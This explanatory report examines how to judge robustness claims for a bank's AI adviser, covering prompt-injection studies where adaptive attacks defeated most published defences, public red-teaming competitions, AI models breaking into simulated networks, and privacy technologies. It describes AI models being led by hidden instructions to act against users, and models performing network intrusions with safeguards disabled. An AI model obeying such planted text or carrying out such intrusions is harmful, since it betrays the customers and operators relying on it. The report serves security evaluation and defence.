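Both approaches suit images better than text because engineers can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the usual noise has no clear meaning for a model that reads from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers have tried other changes, such as masking words. *CluCERT* (2025) notes that earlier methods of this kind need a lot of computation because they run the language model repeatedly, and proposes one that needs less.

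*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers a guarantee for models that process both pictures and text, but it covers only changes to the picture. According to the paper, the standard approach requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input. The paper also studies how the guarantee shrinks when fewer samples are used.

*LipNeXt* avoids sampling by limiting how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, so its guarantee is certain rather than probable. The method works on models with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. That was a large step for this kind of work, but leading chatbots can be far larger. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has nearly 3 trillion parameters.

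A radius also describes only small changes, and a paragraph of instructions hidden in a web page is a large one. None of these methods guarantees that the bank's adviser will ignore such a paragraph, so the evidence about the model itself comes from testing. The bank can more easily get a firm guarantee from the ordinary software around the model, for example by blocking every transfer that the customer has not confirmed on a separate screen.

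### What a clean test shows

Suppose the bank's specialists make 300 attempts to trick the adviser and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the bank can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is no higher than about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

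A 1% failure rate sounds low, but attackers can try again. With 100 independent tries, the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

After 300 tries it is 95%.

Both calculations treat attacks as random draws. The 1% ceiling assumes that future attacks will resemble the 300 in the test, but a criminal will look for a kind of attack that the specialists didn't think of. The 63% assumes that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier tries. An attacker who adapts learns from each failure, so later tries may have a much better chance. Once he has a method that works, he can use it on every customer, so the bank can learn very little about its losses from a failure rate per attempt.

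Real success rates can also be lower than the formula predicts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* cites Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which faced an automated attacker while working on programming tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.) If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have grown from 4.7% to 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates were probably lower because some targets are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts on those keep failing. The bank therefore has to test repeated attacks rather than calculate their risk from a single-attempt rate.

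Nasr and colleagues conclude that even the best test result for a defence shows only that the testers failed to break it. That result is stronger evidence for the defence if the testers tried hard.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

Many developers test defences against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. In the automated attacks, a program proposed an attack, observed the result, revised it and tried again. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 human testers.

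Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on that task. The success rate of attacks against it rose from as low as 1% on the fixed test to above 95%. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate program that screens text for suspicious instructions, did better than similar detectors, but 71% of attacks still got through. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

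These figures are for strong attackers. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and when testing detectors they gave the attacker the detector's confidence score, which a bank could keep secret. They also followed each defence's original test procedure, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. A casual fraudster would do much worse, and the researchers accept that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But the study shows that the near-zero figures do not measure security against a determined attacker.

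Later work also finds that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but the size of the gap varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat each of eight defences more than half of the time. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that did well on one set of tasks often did badly on others, so switching to a different fixed test can be enough to expose a weakness.

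*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of nine defensive set-ups against an automated attacker, which refined its methods over hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets. The attacker made more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

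This result is encouraging for only some of the bank's problems. A program can search an answer for a customer's account number, but it can't easily recognise that a hidden instruction has led the adviser to recommend a bad fund, because bad advice looks much like good advice.

### Public red-teaming competitions

Companies now also invite the public to attack their models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in March and April of that year in which participants could attack 22 models, either directly in conversation or through hidden instructions.

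Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition that tested only attacks using hidden instructions. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Its sponsors included AI developers and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. In the 41 scenarios, the AI used online tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

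Attacks succeeded against all 13 models. Overall, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of weaknesses to find.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because a skilled team with more time might beat the average success rate of 464 volunteers, and the researchers note that a few experts had a disproportionate influence on the results. Most of the models ran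 with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so they might perform differently in normal use.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, about a ninth of the 4.7% that the automated attacker achieved on its first attempt. The two tests used different tasks, attackers and definitions of success. A company can truthfully quote whichever figure it prefers, so a success rate means little without a description of the test.

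The competitions have since become regular. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025 and in five periods of 2026 up to August. It also describes a new three-week contest with large prizes in which people attack real AI products rather than simulations. Those conditions should be closer to what customers face, because a product includes the filters and permissions around the model.

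### When the attacker is an AI

A threat model also has to be updated as attackers' abilities change, and in 2026 they changed quickly. The AI Security Institute measures how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks. In April, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts.

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave results for a much harder network. Zero Energy imitates the systems of a company that does sensitive research. The institute built it with a security firm and had experts review its design. Unlike earlier networks, it contained no deliberate weak route for the models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the figures for three OpenAI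 models.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

By the same arithmetic, 12 successes in 12 runs mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably at least 78%. The five hours in the headline is the time its fastest run took.

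The conditions limit what follows for a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists them:

- The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking, so the results do not describe the public versions.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as intruders who already had a foothold.
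- The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through.

The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that completes every run might have managed something harder. That is a fair description of the models' skills, but they might do worse against a live company, where a security team could detect them and cut them off.

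Zero Energy tested AI's ability to attack an ordinary network, not to trick an AI adviser with hidden text. The test is still relevant to the bank because its adviser runs on an ordinary network. If a model can do for $168 the kind of work the bank paid specialists to do for a month, many more attackers may soon be able to afford it, and a test from last spring is already out of date. The bank can also use such models to test its own defences, and it would be unwise to wait for criminals to do so first.

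### What protection costs

A company that reports only the attacks its safeguards blocked leaves out their side effects, the most visible of which is the refusal of harmless requests. Suppose the bank's adviser receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will block 9 attacks and about 1,000 harmless messages, so over 99% of its alarms will be false. If the bank makes the detector less sensitive, more attacks get through. Nasr and colleagues found this trade-off in practice. Detectors missed attacks that looked like routine office notes, and could not have caught them without blocking many more harmless messages.

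Protection can also slow a service down. MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the model a second time with a harmless request and checks whether the model tries to take the same actions. This roughly doubles the computation. Randomised smoothing multiplies it by thousands, which might be acceptable for analysing a medical scan but not for answering a chat message.

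The third drawback is lost ability, which the Chinese developer Moonshot has measured. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't recall a downloaded model or monitor its use, so Moonshot tried to limit misuse beforehand by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material included solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%.

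Because Moonshot compared two versions of the same model, the difference of 9.5 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of the cuts' effect. The cuts make the model less useful to criminals, but also to security staff who want to check their own systems. The protection is modest, because the cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. The released version is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3.

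### Signs of a weak robustness claim

Suppose the bank's app tells customers: "Our AI adviser withstood a month of expert attacks." That may be true and still mean little. Several signs should make a reader doubt such a claim:

- It does not say who the attackers were meant to be, or what they were allowed to know and do. Experts who only chatted with the adviser never tested whether a web page could mislead it.
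- It rests on a fixed list of known attacks, or on testers who knew nothing about the defence and had no chance to adapt.
- It gives a success rate without the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, the answer was 4.7% or 63.0% depending on that number.
- It uses words such as "guaranteed" or "certified" without stating which property holds, and for which inputs.
- The test covered an older version of the system, or one with different tools and safeguards from those that customers get.
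- An AI judge counted the successes and no person checked its work. Nasr and colleagues warn that attackers can fool such judges too, and they verified all their own successful attacks by hand.
- It leaves out how many harmless requests the system refused. An adviser that refuses everything will never leak anything.
- It mentions no failures at all. Testers who try hard usually find something, so a report that describes what they broke, how the bank fixed it and what happened in the retest is more convincing than a perfect score.

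## Protecting personal data with technical means

Even if a bank's AI adviser resists every attack, the bank can still read what customers tell it. Engineers can limit what the bank and others learn, but each technique guards against different parties. A customer may fear the bank itself, a curious employee, a hacker, a government that demands the bank's records, or a stranger who gets the adviser to repeat something it learned from her data. The table shows which of them each technique protects her from when engineers use it well.

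| Technique | The company | Its staff | Hackers on its servers | The state | Other users of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, noise added on the device | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Differential privacy, noise added by the company | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Federated learning with secure aggregation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Trusted execution environment | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |
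| Secure multi-party computation | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor, only partly protects a user's data from the company that processes it, because the company usually writes the software that runs inside. A government might also force the company to change that software. In secure multi-party computation, several organisations each hold a piece of the data that is meaningless on its own, so the protection ends if they pool their pieces, whether by choice or under a court order.

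Google's *Responsible Development And Use of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2025) divides the techniques into those that isolate data and those that anonymise it. Isolation controls who sees the data during processing, while anonymisation limits what the results reveal about a person. Companies often combine the two because a model trained in isolation can still include a customer's address in its output to a stranger.

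None of the techniques controls what the company uses the data for. Google's paper describes how advertisers match their customer lists with Google's data inside a trusted execution environment. This protects the lists from snooping, but the customers still get targeted advertisements.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that one person's data changes the output of a calculation only slightly. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that are identical except for one person's entry, and let M be a calculation that includes some randomness. M is differentially private, with parameter ε (epsilon), if

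P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S]

for every such pair of data sets and every set S of possible outputs. In words, changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε. A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. At zero, the output does not depend on anyone's data and is useless.

Randomised response, an older survey method, shows how differential privacy works. Suppose a bank wants to know how many of its customers have hidden a debt from their partner. Each customer tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 3/4.

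A customer with a hidden debt says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one without says it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. If the bank thought a particular customer had a 10% chance of having a hidden debt, the odds were 1 to 9. Her "yes" can raise them to 3 to 9, a 25% chance, so she can still plausibly say that her answer came from the coin toss.

The bank can nevertheless estimate the share for all its customers. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is

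(3/4) × p + (1/4) × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

If 40% say "yes", then p/2 is 0.15 and the estimated true share is 30%.

Protection weakens quickly as epsilon grows because epsilon is an exponent. At an epsilon of 10, the odds that a guess about a person is right can change by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A suspicion with a 0.1% chance of being right could then become 96% certain. Most results would reveal much less than this worst case, but the guarantee does not rule it out.

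Repeated questions also weaken the protection. If the bank asks about the same debt ten times and the customer tosses new coins each time, the epsilons add up to about 11. Ten "yes" answers would multiply the odds that the true answer is "yes" by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. A company that quotes an epsilon for one day's data therefore leaves out most of the privacy loss for someone who uses its app every day.

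Differential privacy does not prevent people from using general facts to draw conclusions about someone. If a survey finds that most gamblers hide debts, a gambler's partner may suspect her of doing so, even if she never took part in the survey.

#### Who adds the noise

In randomised response, customers add random noise to their answers before sending them, so the company never has the true answers to lose, sell or hand over. Engineers call this local differential privacy. In central differential privacy, the company collects the true answers and adds noise only to what it publishes.

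The central version is much more accurate. With 1,000 customers and an epsilon of 1.1, the coin-toss estimate of the number of hidden debts is typically off by about 22. A bank that held the true answers could publish the count with noise that typically changed it by about one. But customers would have to trust the bank with their answers, so the central version doesn't help those who fear the bank. A company that advertises "differential privacy" should say which version it means.

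#### Training a model with differential privacy

Developers can use the central version of differential privacy to stop a model from memorising its training data. Training normally adjusts the model in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* lists the main tools for making this process private.

1. The software selects a random batch of examples.
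2. It calculates how each example would change the model, and shrinks any change above a fixed limit. This is called clipping.
3. It adds the changes together, adds random noise, and adjusts the model.
4. It keeps account of how much of the total epsilon the training has used.
5. Auditors attack the model to check that it leaks no more than the accounts allow.

Clipping limits how much any one example can influence the model, and added noise hides the small influence that remains. Both also make it harder for the model to learn anything rare.

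How much differential privacy reduces a model's quality depends on the task and on what the model already knows. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) compared four ways of training a model to assign diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries. At epsilons of 4 and 6, the best method achieved up to 63% of the performance of a model trained without privacy protection. Attackers who tried to tell whether a particular record had been in the training data did about as well as random guessing.

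*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) reports results for five collections of chest X-rays. With epsilon no higher than 1, models trained from scratch scored between 50 and 53, where guessing would score about 50. On two of the collections, models trained from scratch did barely better without privacy protection, so the added noise was not the only cause of the low scores. Models first trained on similar images scored between 74 and 91. The privacy guarantee does not cover the people in those earlier images, so a hospital that uses this approach needs another way to protect them, or images that it can safely treat as public.

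Relaxing the privacy guarantee may recover little of the lost performance. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.926 on one task without privacy protection, 0.871 at an epsilon of 3, and 0.874 at the weaker setting of 8. Google Research's *VaultGemma* reports diminishing returns from raising epsilon alone, so developers also need more data or computing.

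Google trained the language model VaultGemma with differential privacy from the start. *Google researchers released VaultGemma, an open weights model redacting personal information* explains that most earlier work protected only fine-tuning, a later stage of training, and that this cannot reliably remove what a model has already memorised. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the model has 1 billion parameters and was trained on the same mixture of data as Gemma 2. Its epsilon is at most 2, and its delta, the probability that the inequality allows as slack, is about one in ten billion.

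The Decoder's *Google's VaultGemma shows the struggle to balance privacy and performance in AI* reports that protecting privacy reduced the model's performance to roughly that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Google found no sign in early tests that VaultGemma reproduced its training data. It was the largest open model of its kind, but Kimi K3 has about 3,000 times as many parameters, so VaultGemma does not show that developers could train a leading chatbot this way.

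An epsilon of 2 also protects less than it seems to, because it applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) rather than to each person. If someone's phone number appears in 50 such sequences, the combined bound is an epsilon of 100, which guarantees nothing in practice.

### Federated learning with secure aggregation

Federated learning trains a model on data that stays where it is, for example on people's phones. Secure aggregation hides each phone's contribution from the company's server.

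1. The server sends the current model to a group of phones.
2. Each phone trains the model on its own data and works out how the model should change.
3. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its change and the other subtracts it.
4. The phones send these disguised changes to the server, which adds them up. The random numbers cancel out, leaving the true total.
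5. The server updates the model and starts again.

Three phones, A, B and C, have true changes of 4, 7 and 1. A and B agree on 20, A and C on 5, and B and C on 9. A sends 4 + 20 + 5 = 29, B sends 7 − 20 + 9 = −4, and C sends 1 − 5 − 9 = −13. None of these numbers reveals the phone's true change, but they add up to 12, the same total as the true changes.

The total can still reveal something, especially if few phones take part or one person's data is unusual. *Privacy Enhancing Technologies in AI systems*, a chapter of an EU training course, therefore recommends combining federated learning with differential privacy. It also describes the drawbacks. The phones have to exchange data with the server many times, and the model may be less accurate because the data differ so much from phone to phone. If a phone loses its connection halfway through, the others have to help remove its random numbers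 from the total.

Google's paper describes how the company used privacy techniques to find, in two days, 3,600 Indonesian words missing from its phone keyboard's vocabulary. Google is also working with Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, on using federated learning to detect fraud without pooling the banks' records. Federated learning protects data only while a model is being trained, so a bank's AI adviser still has to read the questions customers ask it.

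### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A phone can keep a user's question private by answering it on the device. Google's paper gives the example of Live Translate, which runs in an isolated part of Android so that audio does not reach Google. But the most capable models need far more memory and computing power than a phone has, so most questions have to go to a data centre.

In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts a protected area of memory and blocks other programs, including the operating system, from accessing it, so even the machine's operator cannot read the data inside. A remote user cannot check these protections directly, so her device requests proof of them through a process called remote attestation.

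1. When the protected software starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, a short number that would change if anyone altered a single character of the code.
2. The processor puts the fingerprint in a report, along with a fresh encryption key, and signs the report with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have.
3. The user's device checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, which shows that the report came from a genuine chip.
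4. It compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If the fingerprint is not on the list, the device sends nothing.
5. Otherwise it encrypts the question with the key in the report, so that only the protected software can read it.
6. The software answers, encrypts the answer and erases the question.

Attestation shows which code is running, but not whether that code does what its operator claims or is free of mistakes. Google's paper describes an attestation as proof that data "is processed as intended", which is true only if someone has inspected the code and found that it does what the company intended, and if the user agrees with that intention.

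Accuracy is unaffected because the model runs as usual, and the loss of speed is usually small. Most of the burden comes from using special hardware, providing software that outsiders can inspect, and giving up tools that engineers normally use. Engineers take longer to repair a failing server when they cannot look inside it.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Secure multi-party computation replaces trust in a chip with trust that several organisations will not conspire. For example, three banks can use it to calculate their combined fraud losses without revealing their individual losses. A bank that lost 50 million splits this figure into three random numbers that add up to 50, such as 81, −40 and 9. It keeps one and gives one to each of the other banks, which do the same with their own losses. Each bank then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the result. The three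 results add up to the total loss.

Addition is easy this way, but multiplication requires the parties to exchange extra messages, and a neural network performs billions of multiplications. The connections between the parties can therefore slow the calculation more than their computers do. The result may also reveal the inputs. If only two banks took part, each could subtract its own loss from the total and learn the other's.

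Homomorphic encryption lets a single computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a much simplified example, a customer wants a server to add 7 and 5 without revealing the numbers or their sum. She adds secret numbers, 100 and 200, and sends 107 and 205. The server returns 312, and she subtracts 300 to get 12.

Real schemes support multiplication as well as addition, which is enough to run an approximate version of a neural network. They hide data partly by adding small random errors. These errors grow with each operation, so a long calculation needs repeated, computationally intensive steps to shrink them. According to the EU course, the computing demands are very high and real-time use is difficult.

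Homomorphic encryption would be far too slow for a conversation with a large chatbot, so companies use it for small tasks. Apple has used it to let an iPhone identify a landmark in a photograph by searching a database on Apple's servers, without showing Apple what is in the picture. In principle, it would suit the customer who fears her bank better than any other technique would, but it is the least practical for an AI adviser she talks to.

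### What companies have built

Three large technology companies have chosen trusted execution environments for AI features that handle personal data.

Apple published the design of Private Cloud Compute in June 2024. An iPhone handles simple requests itself and sends harder ones to servers built with Apple's own chips. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the servers are running software listed in a public log, which Apple can add to but cannot secretly delete from. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, so an attacker inside Apple could not easily steer one person's requests to a compromised server. The servers keep nothing after they answer, and the design gives Apple's engineers no way to log in. Apple lets researchers inspect the software and has offered up to $1 million to anyone who can run their own code on the servers with full privileges.

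Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025, initially for Pixel phone features such as summaries of voice recordings. It runs Google's Gemini models on the company's own AI chips in a sealed environment, and the phone verifies the servers through attestation. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found, among other flaws, that the timing of messages through a relay could identify users in some conditions. Google considered the risk low. NCC Group concluded that the design strongly limited exposure of users' data unless Google, as a whole organisation, decided otherwise, which is the possibility that worries people who distrust Google.

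WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption prevents its owner, Meta, from reading messages, but an AI model has to read them to summarise them. In April 2025, Meta's engineers described Private Processing, an optional system that sends messages to a trusted execution environment to be summarised. The phone uses an anonymous credential to prove that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. It then connects through an outside relay and checks the servers' software against a list held by a third party. The servers do not keep the messages. Even so, people who use the feature get a weaker guarantee than before, because ordinary encrypted messages are readable only on the phones of the people in the conversation, while the privacy of a summary also depends on Meta's software and other manufacturers' chips.

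All three designs let outsiders detect when the company changes the software. Most users therefore rely on researchers to check for changes, and on the company to have published everything that matters.

### How protection fails

#### An epsilon too large to mean much

Some researchers use differential privacy to rewrite personal texts before anyone else reads them. *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation* (2026) tested such methods at epsilons of 250, 750 and 1,500. At 250, the factor e^ε has 109 digits, so the formal guarantee rules out practically nothing. One method still damaged the texts badly at that setting, with an automated coherence score of 0.184, compared with 0.393 for the baseline.

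The damage suggests that such methods may hide more than their epsilons guarantee. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) supports this by measuring how well attackers could tell texts apart after rewriting. With two methods whose official epsilons were as high as 1,000 or 2,500, attackers could barely tell the texts apart, but the texts also became much less useful. Methods that altered individual words had lower official epsilons but hid personal attributes less well. Epsilon is an upper limit on leakage, so a high value means the guarantee is weak but does not show how much information actually leaks. Buyers therefore need more than epsilon to choose between different methods.

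#### Flaws in the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted data passing through. Identical data produced identical encrypted text, which let them recover secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestation reports.

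With such a key, an attacker can sign a report falsely stating that approved software is running. The user's phone would then accept the report and send its data. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most hackers lack but the operator of the data centre has, and a trusted execution environment is supposed to keep the operator out. Chip makers generally exclude such physical attacks from their guarantees, so a service also needs locked buildings, guards and records of who touched which machine, none of which users can verify from a phone.

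#### Data outside the protected part

An app may save and back up an answer it receives from a protected server, then send the developer a crash report containing part of it. The bank's adviser might analyse a customer's finances in a sealed environment while an ordinary database records that she asked about bankruptcy, and when. Relays and anonymous credentials exist because such details about a request can be as revealing as its content.

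Promises to delete data give less protection than systems that never store it. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI objected, but because it had stored the conversations, it had to keep them for months.

Google's paper uses the term "privacy washing" for false promises of protection. A company can be guilty of this without lying if it describes a sealed environment accurately but doesn't mention the records it keeps outside it.

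#### A model that repeats its training data

Language models can memorise names, addresses and whole documents. Once a model has memorised them, encryption and sealed servers do not prevent a leak, because the model can include the information in an ordinary answer to an authorised user.

Attackers can also learn personal information without getting the model to repeat a text. In a membership inference attack, they test whether a model predicts a document unusually well, which suggests that the document was in the training data. If the data came from a cancer clinic, the fact that a patient's record was included is enough on its own to reveal a diagnosis.

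*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) measured the effect of differential privacy on GPT-2, an old and small language model, using a collection of clinical notes. It compared perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model had a perplexity of 7.7 on notes it had trained on and a noticeably higher one on notes it had not. With differential privacy, the two figures were within 0.1 of each other, so an attacker could learn little from the difference. But the model also predicted all the notes less well, with a perplexity of 26.6 at an epsilon of about 6.4 and 33.1 at an epsilon of about 0.2.

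Some organisations instead train models on synthetic data, which another model generates to resemble the real records. The EU course warns that synthetic records can still reproduce the distinctive traits of real people. The rarer a patient's condition, the more easily a synthetic record can identify them.

### What the 2026 findings on encryption change

In late 2026, AI systems found weaknesses in some of the mathematics on which encryption depends. They produced two separate sets of findings, which affect different techniques.

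On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack on structured lattices, a type of mathematical object that many modern encryption schemes use. The attack bears most directly on homomorphic encryption. Yun (2022) explains in *Estimating the Security of Ring Learning with Errors (RLWE)* that many homomorphic schemes depend on a problem called learning with errors, in which an attacker must recover secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are versions with extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption faster and keys smaller. Wenger, Saxena and colleagues (2024) note that NIST, the US standards agency, has standardised schemes from this family to resist quantum computers, and that HomomorphicEncryption.org has standardised others for computing on sensitive data.

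The new attack exploits the extra structure and needs a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives the attack's running time as roughly n^(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed. Experts had expected a running time closer to 2ⁿ. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 1,024 to 2,048 multiplies n^(log n) by only about two million, compared with a 309-digit number for 2ⁿ. Enlarging the keys in this way therefore adds much less security than designers had assumed.

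However, those constants are enormous. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the NIST standards, and that older attacks need less computation. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, based on work by OpenAI. These run on ordinary computers and improve slightly on what theory had allowed.

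CIRG's estimates of the resources the attack needs apply to the NIST standards and not necessarily to homomorphic encryption. The standards it examined keep n at 256 and gain strength by using more components, while homomorphic schemes often use a single component with n in the thousands or tens of thousands. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an update by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to which the resources needed grow exponentially with the number of components. The attack may therefore be better suited to homomorphic encryption, which needs its own estimate, although it is safe from this attack until someone builds a very large quantum computer.

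Experts differ on how worried to be about the longer term. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, expects cryptographers to return to unstructured lattices, and had wondered years earlier why they risked using structured ones. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, regards such discoveries as a normal part of making encryption stronger and says the attack would need resources "of astronomical proportions". She co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, so she has an interest in reassuring people, but CIRG's estimate supports her view of the present danger. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that use the NIST standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

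Aaronson's alternative would further slow homomorphic encryption, which is already slow and relies on structure to process many numbers at once. The decision matters most for data that stays sensitive for decades, such as genetic data, because someone could copy the encrypted data today and wait for computers that can decrypt it. Today's card payment records would be of little use to them by then.

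The other findings are weaknesses in some of the encryption that the internet already uses. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that unreleased models had helped them find these weaknesses, but the details are secret. The companies say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

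The affected schemes have not been named, so outsiders cannot say exactly which privacy systems depend on them. Trusted execution environments would be the most exposed if digital signatures are among them, since an attacker who could forge a signature could forge an attestation report without touching the chip. Secure aggregation would also be weakened if the flaw affected how phones agree on their secret numbers. An earlier result is less concerning. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack on AES, the cipher that protects most stored data, but the attack worked only on a shortened version that no production system uses.

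Differential privacy is unaffected by any of this because its guarantee comes from random noise. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power cannot work out how a customer's coin landed. Splitting a number into random pieces, as the three banks did, is equally safe as long as the banks do not collude, but they still need sound encryption to send each other the pieces.

For the rest, CIRG recommends combining schemes that depend on different mathematics, so that one discovery does not break them all. It also recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. An app can switch schemes with a software update, but a server whose processor signs attestation reports with an old scheme may need new firmware from the manufacturer or a new processor.

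## Whether privacy guarantees make people more willing to share data or use AI

Researchers have tested whether telling people how their data is protected makes them more willing to share it. The studies usually describe a hypothetical request for data, vary the explanation of the protection, and ask people whether they would agree. Good explanations help people understand a privacy technique but rarely make them more willing to share. Most of this evidence concerns medical records, health apps and smart home devices rather than AI advisers, and it records what people say they would do.

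### Explaining a trusted execution environment

In *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to explain trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor, to people who had never heard of them. They collected 36 existing explanations and used the common elements to write 12 short ones, some in technical terms and others in plain words. Half named a specific threat that the environment blocks: malicious software elsewhere on the computer.

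In the first of two surveys in early 2024, 469 US adults each read one explanation and imagined two situations, joining a medical study and buying a smart home device. Some versions of each situation involved AI. Participants said how willing they would be to join the study or buy the device, rated how safe they thought their data would be, and answered ten true-or-false questions.

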